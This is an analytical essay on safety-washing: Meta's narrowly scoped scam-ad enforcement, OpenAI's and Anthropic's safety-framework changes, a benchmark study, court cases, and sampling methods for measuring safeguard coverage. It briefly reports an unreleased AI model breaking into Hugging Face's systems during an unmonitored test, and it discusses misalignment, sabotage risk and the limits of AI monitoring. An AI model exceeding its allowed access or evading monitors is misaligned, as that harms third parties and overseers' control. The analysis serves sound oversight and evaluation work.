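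The $135 million limit on lost revenue was less strict than it looks beside the $3.5 billion Meta was earning every six months from the scam adverts that carried the most legal risk. When Meta removes an advert, another advertiser usually takes the space. If the replacement paid 90 percent as much, the team could remove $1.35 billion of scam adverts before Meta lost $135 million. Meta also planned to cut the share of revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1 percent to 7.3 percent by the end of 2025, which would have been hard under a strict limit with no replacement adverts.

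Checking the identity of every advertiser would cost more. Meta's staff estimated that it would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking unverified advertisers could eventually cost up to 4.8 percent of revenue, or roughly $8 billion based on 2024 revenue. Stone said that verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside other tools. An analysis in Taiwan gives him some support. Verified advertisers there still produced a fair amount of problematic advertising, though unverified ones produced twice as much, according to the full version of the last Reuters story in Carrier Management, an insurance magazine.

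Meta has since widened verification. Verified advertisers supplied 55 percent of its revenue in 2024 and 70 percent by 2025, and Meta (2026) set a goal of 90 percent by the end of 2026. Meta says the rest will come from low-risk businesses, such as a local ice cream shop, but the target does not guarantee this. If scams bring in 3 to 4 percent of revenue, as Amin suggested, all of that revenue could come from the unverified 10 percent.

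Meta's handling of advertisers from China shows most clearly that it could reduce banned adverts when it tried. The Chinese government blocks Facebook, but Chinese companies may advertise on it to people abroad, and in 2024 they paid Meta over $18 billion. Meta calculated that about 19 percent of this came from adverts for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9 percent in the second half of the year. Then, after what an internal document called a strategy "pivot" and a "follow-up from Zuck", Meta asked the team to pause and later disbanded it. By the middle of 2025 the share had risen to about 16 percent.

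Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered it disbanded but had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere, including in China. *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025) quotes Stone as also claiming that the teams doubled their goal for reducing scams and that user reports of scam adverts fell by well over half in 15 months.

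The rules on adverts stayed the same throughout, so Meta reduced its enforcement in China, not the scope of the rules. Still, the fall to 9 percent makes it unlikely that technical difficulty explains most of the later rise. On $18 billion of sales, the difference between 9 and 16 percent is about $1.3 billion a year. The reported drop in user complaints is a weaker answer than it sounds, because people who expect no response may stop reporting. Meta's own staff estimated that in 2023 the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent of users' valid reports about scam messages.

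In one case the motive is explicit. In May 2025, Meta staff found that 800 accounts had placed $28 million of prohibited Chinese adverts in a month. Most of the spending came from accounts belonging to large advertising agencies, which had special protection from automatic removal. When somebody asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The staff proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the $28 million. Meta said these numbers weren't final and that it had removed many dozens of accounts.

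### Who decides, and who pays for the harm

Asked about incentives, Agranovich said that "scams are bad for business" because they undermine trust in the advertising that Meta depends on. Rob Leathern, who used to run Meta's business integrity work, made much the same point to Lazarus while criticising the company's record. Both are probably right over the long run, because if people stop trusting adverts on Facebook, honest advertisers will pay less for them.

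However, Meta's calculations suggested that it would bear only a small part of the harm. It expected penalties of up to $1 billion, and staff wrote in November 2024 that six months' income from the legally riskiest scam adverts almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement. In the same document, they wrote that the leadership had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy.

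In 2024 Taiwan required large platforms to verify all advertisers, and its regulators told Meta it would be fined $180,000 for each unverified scam advert. Meta's staff calculated that the fines for disobeying would exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan, and the company rushed to comply. The technology and the scammers had not changed, so the threat of fines is the obvious explanation for the wider scope of verification. Meta could have acted sooner, since according to the documents it could introduce verification in any country in under six weeks.

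Estimates of the benefit vary. Taiwan's digital ministry reported that the rate of investment scam adverts fell by 96 percent and that of impersonation scam adverts by 94 percent, but it had also built an AI system to scan adverts and set up a reporting portal. Meta's tests in Taiwan and Singapore found that verification immediately reduced scam adverts by up to 29 percent. Much of that harm moved to other countries, because when Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same adverts more often elsewhere. Meta staff recognised that the revenue moved with the harm, and wrote that only worldwide verification would avoid this.

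A national rule therefore gives the company little reason to protect people in countries without one. But pressure on Meta has spread to other jurisdictions. Stanciuc (2026), in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, describes a suit filed in October asking the court to make Meta give up its profits from the adverts. On 3 December the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) proposed advertiser verification among other remedies. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover. That would be around $12 billion based on Meta's 2025 revenue of over $200 billion, which is more than Meta earns from scams in a year by Amin's estimate. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and pointed to the 159 million scam adverts it had removed in a year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator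 calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026).

### What regulators could see

Meta's Ad Library is a public, searchable database of adverts on Facebook and Instagram. In 2024, Japanese regulators were using it as what Meta's staff called a "simple test" of how well the company dealt with scams. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser. Its staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users searched for to find scams, ran those searches repeatedly, and deleted the fraudulent adverts they found from the library and the platforms. After a few months they found fewer than 100 in a week, and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose the verification rule.

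Stone said this was not misleading, because the deleted adverts were gone from Meta's platforms too, and fewer scams in the library meant fewer scams overall. The deletions did protect people, but they also made the searches useless for measuring the scams that remained. Suppose 10,000 scam adverts are running and the regulators' usual searches would find 500 of them. Deleting those 500 reduces the number of scams by 5 percent, but the regulators see a drop of 100 percent. Staff described the aim as making problematic adverts "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists", which is hard to reconcile with Stone's account.

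Meta then built lists of likely searches for other countries and made the method part of a "general global playbook" for delaying verification rules. Stone disputed that the company had tried to stall or weaken regulation.

Certificates have a similar limitation even when nobody manipulates them. In 2025 the British advertising body IAB UK gave Meta its Gold Standard, which is meant to reassure advertisers that its holders follow good practice. After critics objected, IAB UK's head of policy told a conference that the body had never claimed the certificate was a complete solution to online fraud, The Media Leader reported. A company can honestly meet the standard even if it doesn't cover most scams.

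The premise about visibility is weaker for fraud than for many other harms, though, because stolen money leaves records. Without needing Meta's data, a British regulator found that Meta's platforms were involved in 54 percent of payment scam losses in 2023, and Singapore's police reported in February 2024 that over 90 percent of the country's social media fraud victims had been scammed through Facebook or Instagram. Banks keep no comparable records of harassment or of a teenager's dependency on a chatbot.

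### Persuasion and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

AI developers write their own safety frameworks, so they also decide which dangers can delay a product. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release. In the original version, OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's autonomy. The April 2025 version tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of research subjects and left persuasion off both lists.

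According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. The company would instead handle persuasion through a restriction on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, investigations of influence operations, and the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave.

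When a tracked capability reaches the level the framework calls High, OpenAI must have sufficient protections in place before it releases the model. Persuasion still has other safeguards, but since its removal from the framework it no longer has a threshold that could hold up a release. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a weaker constraint, since it acknowledges that the company's production models do not yet fully follow it.

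Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators or for its existing usage rules. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objected that persuasion had been one of the best things about the original framework and that other developers' frameworks lacked it.

The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable is probably the main reason persuasion is excluded. The requirement is sensible, because a company has less need to prepare in advance for a harm it can notice and reverse as it develops. But the harm from persuasion may be slow and hard to attribute, so by the time anyone noticed a change in people's political beliefs, it could be difficult to undo. That would arguably make the harm irremediable, and the requirement would then be a reason to keep persuasion in scope.

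A commercial motive is much harder to show here than at Meta. OpenAI's published reasons concern the nature of the risk, and the restriction on political campaigning gives up some potential sales. Another clause addresses competition more openly, allowing OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These are real restrictions, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

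Since then, events have led OpenAI to widen other safeguards. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). During a test, an unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had underestimated the model's abilities and so had not been monitoring it. OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra also seemed close to the framework's highest level of danger in cybersecurity, and on 1 September the company concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. Both reasons for the rewrite concern hacking, so they do not suggest that persuasion will return to the framework.

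OpenAI made the new monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models, even though it adds about 20 percent to the computation required, so the company does not always choose the cheapest scope. The timing still fits the argument about incentives, because OpenAI widened its monitoring after the gap had damaged another company and embarrassed OpenAI itself.

### Insiders and Anthropic's security standard

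In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed ASL-3, a security standard in its Responsible Scaling Policy meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The amended standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. It still covered what Anthropic called basic insider risk, from employees without access to the systems that process the weights. About a week later, Anthropic applied ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

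Anthropic treated stronger protection against insiders as part of its preparations for the next level of security. That order is reasonable if outside criminals are the likelier thieves, since defending against a skilled employee can mean restricting researchers who need the weights every day. But the new wording left out the employees with the easiest access to the weights. A company that cannot yet meet a standard can delay the model, spend more on security, or change the standard, which is by far the cheapest option. The dates are consistent with Anthropic having changed the standard for this reason, but they do not establish it, because a company would also check a rule for unclear wording just before having to apply it.

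A narrower definition need not narrow the safeguard, as Anthropic's later change to its threshold for new biological weapons showed.

### Other explanations for a narrow scope

A company may choose a narrow scope for reasons that have little to do with profit. The explanations predict different things.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Lost revenue | Scope widens when inaction becomes more expensive for the company |
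| Harm to wrongly blocked users | Limits on enforcement count only the losses of honest users |
| Vague definitions | Independent reviewers disagree about the cases left out |
| Legal limits | Scope is wider wherever the law allows it |
| Priority for graver harm | Staff and money move to whatever hurts victims most |

Concern for honest advertisers could justify the 95 percent threshold, since a lower one would reduce precision. But a revenue limit designed to protect them would have counted only money from wrongly blocked adverts, and this one also counted money from scams. Meta also blocked small advertisers after as few as eight flags for financial fraud, while some large accounts collected more than 500 strikes and stayed active. A wrongful ban hurts a large advertiser more, but a large fraudster also does more harm, so size alone doesn't justify a more lenient standard. Strikes per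 advert would be a fairer comparison, because an advertiser with 500 strikes on 100,000 adverts may be more honest than one with eight strikes on 20.

Vagueness is a good explanation for some of the Singapore cases. An offer of 80 percent off a designer brand might be a genuine sale, and a rule against everything "too good to be true" would catch many honest shops. Selling tickets to a concert that doesn't exist, however, is clearly a scam. To find out how many of the 112 cases were borderline, Meta could ask reviewers who had not seen its rules which ones were scams. Vagueness is a stronger defence for OpenAI, because nobody has drawn a clear line between persuading people and manipulating them.

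The law sometimes prevents a company from widening a safeguard, as when the EU's permission to scan for child abuse images lapsed, but nothing comparable stops Meta from verifying advertisers. In the United States the dispute is over Section 230, a law that shields platforms from liability for much of what others post. MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) quotes a consumer group's argument that the law does not give Meta "sweeping immunity". If Meta wins, it will still be free to remove scams, but it will face less liability for leaving them up. Legal liability can also discourage broad promises. MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) reports that Meta argued in court that its terms do not promise the "impossible task" of keeping users from ever seeing misleading content. That defence is easier for a company whose commitments are narrow.

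Stone said Meta had stopped trying to bring Chinese adverts up to the standard of the rest of the world so that it could concentrate on the highest-risk harms to users everywhere. This may well be right, but it depends on how Meta ranks harms. In 2022 it classed scam adverts as a "low severity" problem and told staff to focus on scammers who impersonated celebrities and big brands, because those scams might upset public figures and advertisers. That ranking reflects Meta's losses more closely than the victims'. Meta could support Stone's explanation by publishing where the China team's staff and budget went, along with estimates of what victims lost to each kind of scam.

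An experiment would provide better evidence on the threshold. Meta could ban advertisers at 80 percent certainty in a random sample of cases, have independent reviewers investigate each one, and compare the losses of honest businesses with the fraud prevented. If the lower threshold hurt few honest advertisers, concern about false bans would no longer be a convincing reason to keep the old one.

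## When a claim about a safeguard is safety-washing

Safety-washing means presenting something as a greater gain in safety than the evidence supports. It is a fault in the claim, and the safeguard itself may be good. A company that keeps a safeguard narrow to protect its revenue is not safety-washing if it describes the safeguard accurately.

### From greenwashing to safety-washing

The American environmentalist Jay Westerveld usually gets credit for the word "greenwashing". In a 1986 essay, Westerveld criticised hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels for the planet's sake. In July 2022 Adam Scholl proposed the word "safetywashing" on LessWrong, a forum with many posts about the risks of AI. Scholl's example of greenwashing was the oil company Chevron, which spent millions on television advertisements for a two-acre butterfly reserve that cost it little to maintain. As AI safety attracted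 more money and attention, Scholl expected more people to pass off their projects as safety work. *Beware safety-washing*, a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applied the word to companies that mislead people into thinking their products are safe or that safety is a high priority for them.

People now use the word for three different things:

- A developer presents a gain in capability as a gain in safety.
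- A company presents a narrow safeguard as broad protection.
- A company presents visible activity, such as launching tools or removing posts, as a reduction in harm.

### How Ren and colleagues separated safety from capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond a model's general ability. It started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, ranging from school mathematics to medical exam questions. It arranged the scores in a matrix B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled each column to mean 0 and variance 1.

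They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. If PC₁ is that set of weights, then for model i:

capability score = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This single number accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation among the chat models, so a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others. The scores ranged from 4.85 for a large Mixtral model to −7.56 for a very small Qwen model.

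Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always meant a safer model. They then calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100 percent if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −100 percent if one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 40 percent as low. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent.

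| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives replies of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
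| Human Jailbreaks | Resists jailbreaks that people have written | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. A developer could raise these scores simply by training a larger model. On the benchmarks in the last two rows of the table, more capable models did worse.

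Ren and colleagues also give an example of a company misusing such a score. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one set of questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer, so a prejudiced model will fall back on stereotypes. In another set, the text supplies the answer, so the questions mostly test reading. The designers included these for comparison, and scores on them correlate 76.8 percent with capability. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported results on the reading questions as a measure of safety. Ren and colleagues call this a mistake and do not allege that the company meant to deceive.

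The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence is justified, can mislead in a similar way. Let c be the model's confidence in an answer and P the share of answers at that level of confidence that are right. Then:

Brier score = average of (P − c)² + average of P(1 − P)

Only the first term measures whether the confidence is justified. Suppose one model is always 60 percent confident and is right 60 percent of the time. Its first term is 0 and its Brier score is 0.24. Another model is always 99 percent confident and is right 90 percent of the time, so its score is 0.0081 + 0.09, or about 0.098. Lower is better, so the overconfident model gets a much better score because it is right more often. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure based on the first term alone.

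"Around half" is a rough figure. The popular ranking Chatbot Arena had a measured correlation of 62 percent. Even if the 26 models were independent, that would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 30 to 80 percent. The uncertainty is larger because many of the models come from the same few families. The correlations near 80 or −80 percent are much more reliable.

The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since changed how they train models. Removing weapons knowledge from the training data, for example, could weaken or even reverse the correlation in the last row. Finding out which benchmarks still track general ability would require repeating the calculation on current models.

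### The objection that the gain is real

If a larger model gives fewer dangerous answers to medical questions, fewer patients come to harm, whether the improvement came from safety work or more computing power. This is a good reason not to dismiss a benchmark just because it tracks capability. Such a benchmark can still help a hospital choose between two models.

A drop in harm doesn't show how much of the drop came from safety work. Suppose a company's old model gives 100 dangerous answers per million medical questions, its larger successor gives 40, and safety training reduces that to 30. Patients benefit from the full reduction of 70. But if the company was going to release the larger model anyway, the safety training accounts for only 10 of the 70. Announcing that safety work had cut dangerous answers by 70 percent would be safety-washing, even though dangerous answers did fall by that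 much.

A larger model that scores better on a medical benchmark probably also knows more about making weapons, so its users may suffer fewer accidents while the public faces more risk of misuse. A company that reports only the medical benchmark leaves out the risk of misuse.

A correlation across models does not by itself show that capability caused the higher safety scores. Companies that can afford the largest models can also afford the most safety training, so their models might score well for either reason. Ren and colleagues have some evidence against the safety-training explanation from base models, which have not yet been trained to act as chat assistants. The correlation between TruthfulQA scores and capability was still 69.7 percent among base models, so it seems likely that much of the improvement on that benchmark comes with scale.

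### A test for claims about narrow safeguards

Whether a claim presents a narrow safeguard as broad protection depends on the answers to four questions:

1. What do the words literally assert, and if there is a percentage, what is it a percentage of?
2. Which exclusions does the speaker state, and will people who see the claim also see the exclusions?
3. How much of the harm would an ordinary reader conclude that the safeguard catches?
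4. How much coverage can the speaker show?

A claim about a safeguard is misleading if readers would infer far more coverage than the speaker can show. An evaluator can measure what readers infer by showing the claim to a sample of people and asking how many of 100 harmful cases they think the safeguard would catch. The answers will vary, but a large gap between them and the coverage the speaker can show should be obvious.

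The Internet Watch Foundation's description of hash matching as checking whether a number is in a database is clearly not safety-washing. A reader can tell from it that the check will miss an image nobody has catalogued, and would not expect it to detect grooming. On Yubo, only 2 of 7,720 suspended accounts had shared known images, so hash matching would have covered very little of the abuse the company found, but the description would have been just as honest.

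Suppose Facebook claims that it finds 97 percent of the hate speech it removes before anyone reports it. The claim can be true, but a casual reader will probably conclude that Facebook catches nearly all hate speech. According to the leaked estimate from March 2021, its software removed posts that accounted for only 3 to 5 percent of hateful views. Even if demoting suspect posts prevented half of the remaining views, which is a generous assumption, Facebook would have dealt with only about 52 percent of the problem.

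Whether a figure misleads can depend on where it appears. In the post for Facebook, Rosen said that the rate does not show what the company is missing, so someone who read the whole post had a fair chance of understanding it, unlike someone who saw the 97 percent in a headline. Even stating near the number what it excludes may not be enough, since only 10 of the 21 people who tried Emmerson and colleagues' benchmark dashboard said they understood what its score did not represent.

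Many claims are too vague for the first question to have a definite answer. Cotra (2026) complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify. They report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests. The other questions still apply to a vague claim. If a company says it takes children's safety extremely seriously, and parents conclude that its app catches most predators, the company needs some evidence that the app does.

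One could object that this test makes companies responsible for other people's careless reading. It could also discourage them from publishing anything, because each new number gives critics something to attack. Facebook did not have to publish prevalence or explain the limits of its proactive rate, and it would be bad if companies withheld such figures. The test should therefore use the conclusion most readers would draw, and a company that states its exclusions prominently should get credit even if some people overlook them.

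### Activity presented as a result

Meta said it removed 159 million scam adverts in a year, but that figure doesn't show how many remained. The platform could have had almost no scams left, or billions. When Meta deleted the adverts that Japanese regulators' searches would find, it made the platform look safer than it was.

Giving up money for safety is another kind of activity a company can point to. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responds to criticism from Nathan Calvin. Amodei lists steps that Anthropic took in the past year at a commercial cost, including its biological filters, a delay to its Mythos model and its support for a Californian AI law. He argues that these steps far outweigh the actions Calvin had criticised.

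Costs are fairly good evidence of motive, because a company interested only in appearances would choose something cheaper, but they are weak evidence of effect. A filter that refuses thousands of harmless biology questions loses a company customers whether or not it ever stops an attacker. Amodei also says that the steps had strong safety benefits and, as evidence for the filters, cites potential attempts at weapons misuse that Anthropic had blocked. Those blocked attempts are more relevant evidence of effect, but judging the filters also requires an estimate of how many attempts got through.

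### Whether safety-washing requires intent

Ren and colleagues write that people can present capability gains as safety gains "intentionally or not", and they describe three ways this happens. Companies do this to look responsible, especially when the public or regulators are watching. Researchers describe ordinary work as safety research to win grants. Other work gets the label because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it, perhaps without anyone trying to mislead.

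It seems best to define safety-washing by the gap between a claim and the evidence for it. A definition that required intent would be hard to use, because an evaluator can compare a claim with the evidence but can seldom find out what the speaker was thinking. A parent who relies on a misleading claim is also no better protected if the speaker was sincere.

The term "safety-washing" sounds like an accusation of dishonesty. Calling an honest researcher's paper safety-washing because of a badly chosen benchmark will probably start a quarrel about motives instead of producing a better benchmark. It is fairer to say exactly what the claim overstates, and to allege deceit only with evidence that the speaker knew better. Intent matters a great deal for blame and punishment, and courts can order companies to hand over internal documents that show it.

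### The New Mexico cases against Meta

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, after state investigators set up decoy accounts for fictional children and recorded the sexual content and messages those accounts received. On 24 March 2026, after weighing executives' public statements about safety, jurors returned a $375 million verdict against Meta. They found that Meta had misrepresented how safe its platforms were and had put young users at risk, according to MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026). They also found that the company knew it was damaging children's mental health and hid what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children, according to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026).

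Meta promised to appeal. It says it works hard to keep people safe and has been "transparent about the challenges of identifying and removing bad actors and harmful content". In terms of the four questions, this defence relies on Meta's stated exclusions. It could be a good defence if the parents who heard the executives' assurances also heard the warnings, but parents who hear only a general admission that some bad content gets through don't learn how much of it the company knows about.

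The second phase of the case ended on 6 August, when Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, bringing the total to $942 million. The headline of Raw Story's *Meta branded 'public nuisance' and bludgeoned with 'historic' $567 million judgment* (2026) presents this as a public nuisance ruling, which concerns harm to the public rather than false statements. $420 million of the money must go to treatment services for young people. Meta said it would appeal this ruling too.

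The judge also ordered changes to the platforms. Facebook and Instagram must regularly show banners and screens that explain their protection features, which could correct a false impression without making any feature work better. Other orders could make the safeguards cover more of the harm. Meta must improve its age checks and its response to reports of child sexual abuse, limit how chatbots interact with children, and cap the hours that people under 17 spend on its platforms.

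The March verdict does not establish what share of the harm Meta's safeguards catch. A jury deciding whether statements are misleading compares them with the facts, so a company that catches 80 percent of predators could lose if it claimed to catch 99 percent, while one that catches 5 percent could win if it disclosed that figure. The finding that Meta knowingly harmed children means that serious harm got past the safeguards, but it doesn't give a proportion either.

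The size of the penalty is also a poor measure of harm. New Mexico relied on a 1970 consumer protection law, and the Associated Press estimates that the $375 million penalty would be about $3 billion if adjusted for inflation. Even the full $942 million is about 1.6 percent of Meta's 2025 profit of roughly $60 billion, so it may do little to change the incentives that keep safeguards narrow.

A separate New Mexico case led to a much larger penalty. It concerned privacy and content moderation on Facebook, including the company's conduct after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over misuse of users' data. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reports that the jury found 26 wilful lies on subjects that included hate speech and misinformation. On 21 October 2026 a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, according to Associated Press' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion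 for deceiving users* (2026). That is over 40 percent of Meta's 2025 profit. Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* quotes the judge describing the lies as "systematically broadcast". This jury did find intent, but its verdict doesn't establish how much hate speech or misinformation Facebook failed to catch.

### When the risk is low for another reason

A claim that a product is safe can be correct even if its safeguards contribute little. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic reported a low risk that its models would cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. The rating was up from very low in February, as The Next Web noted.

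METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the adequacy of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

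To see why the reason matters, suppose the risk is the chance that a model has a dangerous aim, times the chance that it could carry out that aim if nothing stopped it, times the chance that the safeguards fail.

| | Dangerous aim | Able to carry it out | Safeguards fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited model, weak safeguards | 10% | 1% | 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Capable model, strong safeguards | 10% | 50% | 1% | 1 in 2,000 |
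| Capable model, weak safeguards | 10% | 50% | 50% | 1 in 40 |

Anyone who saw only the total couldn't tell the first two situations apart. But if a company in the first situation credits its safeguards for the low risk and relies on them when it releases a more capable model, the risk rises fiftyfold.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its conclusion only partly on safeguards. Some of its main claims are about the models themselves, for example that they are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Its claims about mitigation are more cautious. If a model did have such misalignment, the report rates catastrophic harm as only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. It also lists the possibility that models have stronger hidden capabilities than Anthropic believes, which would undermine METR's main reason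 for agreeing. The report is therefore not a clear case of safety-washing, but it would be safety-washing to cite its conclusion as proof that the safeguards work.

People who read only the public version could still overestimate the safeguards. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

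Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions. METR changed some wording and clarified a few points after feedback from the company but did not change its conclusions. A right of veto is normally a reason to discount a favourable review, because an unfavourable one might never be published. That reason is weaker here because the published review was so critical of the company's evidence.

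METR had reached similar conclusions before. METR (2025) agreed that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a low risk of catastrophic sabotage, partly because Opus 4 had limited capabilities, although the model could in theory have been reasoning in misaligned ways that Anthropic's tests would not reveal. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. It accepted the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it.

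Limited capability becomes less reassuring as models improve. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had much greater access to Anthropic's internal data and again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

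## How evaluators can estimate coverage

A company can't show what share of the harm its safeguard catches until somebody has estimated the total. An evaluator with access to everything on the service can estimate that total by checking a random sample. Outsiders usually have to combine incomplete records or rely on what regulators make companies disclose.

### Sampling what the filter let through

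Reviewers can measure a filter's precision by checking only the messages it flags, but to estimate its detection rate, they also have to check messages it passed. Suppose a service carries 10 million messages in a week and its filter flags 10,000 of them. Reviewers check a sample of the flagged messages and find that 90 percent are harmful, so the filter caught about 9,000 harmful messages. They also read a random 20,000 of the messages it passed and find that six, or 0.03 percent, are harmful. This suggests that about 3,000 harmful messages got through. The filter therefore caught about 9,000 of 12,000 harmful messages, or 75 percent.

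This estimate is rough because it depends on only six messages. The reviewers could plausibly have found six if the filter had missed between about 1,100 and 6,500 harmful messages, so it could be catching between 58 and 89 percent of harmful messages. Even if the reviewers had found none, the filter could still have missed about 1,500.

The 75 percent is a detection rate if reviewers were told to mark only messages that the specification covers, and it is coverage if they were told to mark every harmful message. Recording both whether each message is harmful and whether the specification covers it takes little extra time, and it also gives the evaluator the scope share. But a sample of messages will miss harm that happens elsewhere, such as a fraud that ends in a phone call.

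### Sampling more where harm is likelier

When harm is rare, reviewers who sample at random spend nearly all their time on harmless material. They can learn more from the same effort if they sample risky material more heavily and correct for this afterwards. For example, software could score a million messages that a filter passed for risk, and reviewers could then read 1,000 from the high-risk group and 1,000 from the low-risk group.

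| | Messages | Reviewed | Found harmful | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 500 |
| Low risk | 990,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 990 |

Each of the 50 harmful messages in the high-risk sample represents 10 messages, and the one in the low-risk sample represents 990. The estimated total is therefore 1,490, or about 0.15 percent of the million. Without this correction, the estimate would be 2.6 percent, because 51 of the 2,000 sampled messages were harmful. But about two-thirds of the estimated total depends on the single harmful message in the low-risk sample. Sampling high-risk messages more heavily helps most with harm that the software already detects, so reviewers still need a large low-risk sample to find the rest.

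Pinterest has used a more elaborate version every day for over a year, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe. A post's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score, and even posts with very low scores have some chance. A large language model then labels the selected posts according to Pinterest's policies. If C is a post's views, p its chance of selection in each draw, and Y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, then, summing over the selected posts:

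prevalence = Σ(C × Y ÷ p) ÷ Σ(C ÷ p)

In three policy areas, the share of sampled posts that broke the rules was 6 to 11 times as high when Pinterest sampled by risk score and views as when it sampled by views alone. In a simulation, a worse risk score widened the margin of error by up to 63 percent but hardly changed the average estimate. Relying too heavily on the score can also widen the margin of error. At the most extreme setting that Dobi and colleagues tried, it was nearly three times as wide as at the setting Pinterest uses.

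Wrong labels can do more damage than a bad risk score. Let θ be the true prevalence, r the share of violations that the labeller recognises, and f the share of harmless posts that it wrongly labels as violations. Then:

measured prevalence = rθ + f(1 − θ)

If θ is 0.1 percent, r is 90 percent and f is 0.1 percent, the measured prevalence is 0.19 percent, almost double the true value. An evaluator who knows r and f can solve the equation for θ, but a small error in f can change the estimate substantially. If the evaluator believed f was 0.12 percent, they would calculate a prevalence of 0.08 percent. In the example with 10 million messages, if reviewers wrongly marked one harmless message in 10,000, about two of the six would be mistakes, and correcting for them would raise the filter's share from 75 to 82 percent.

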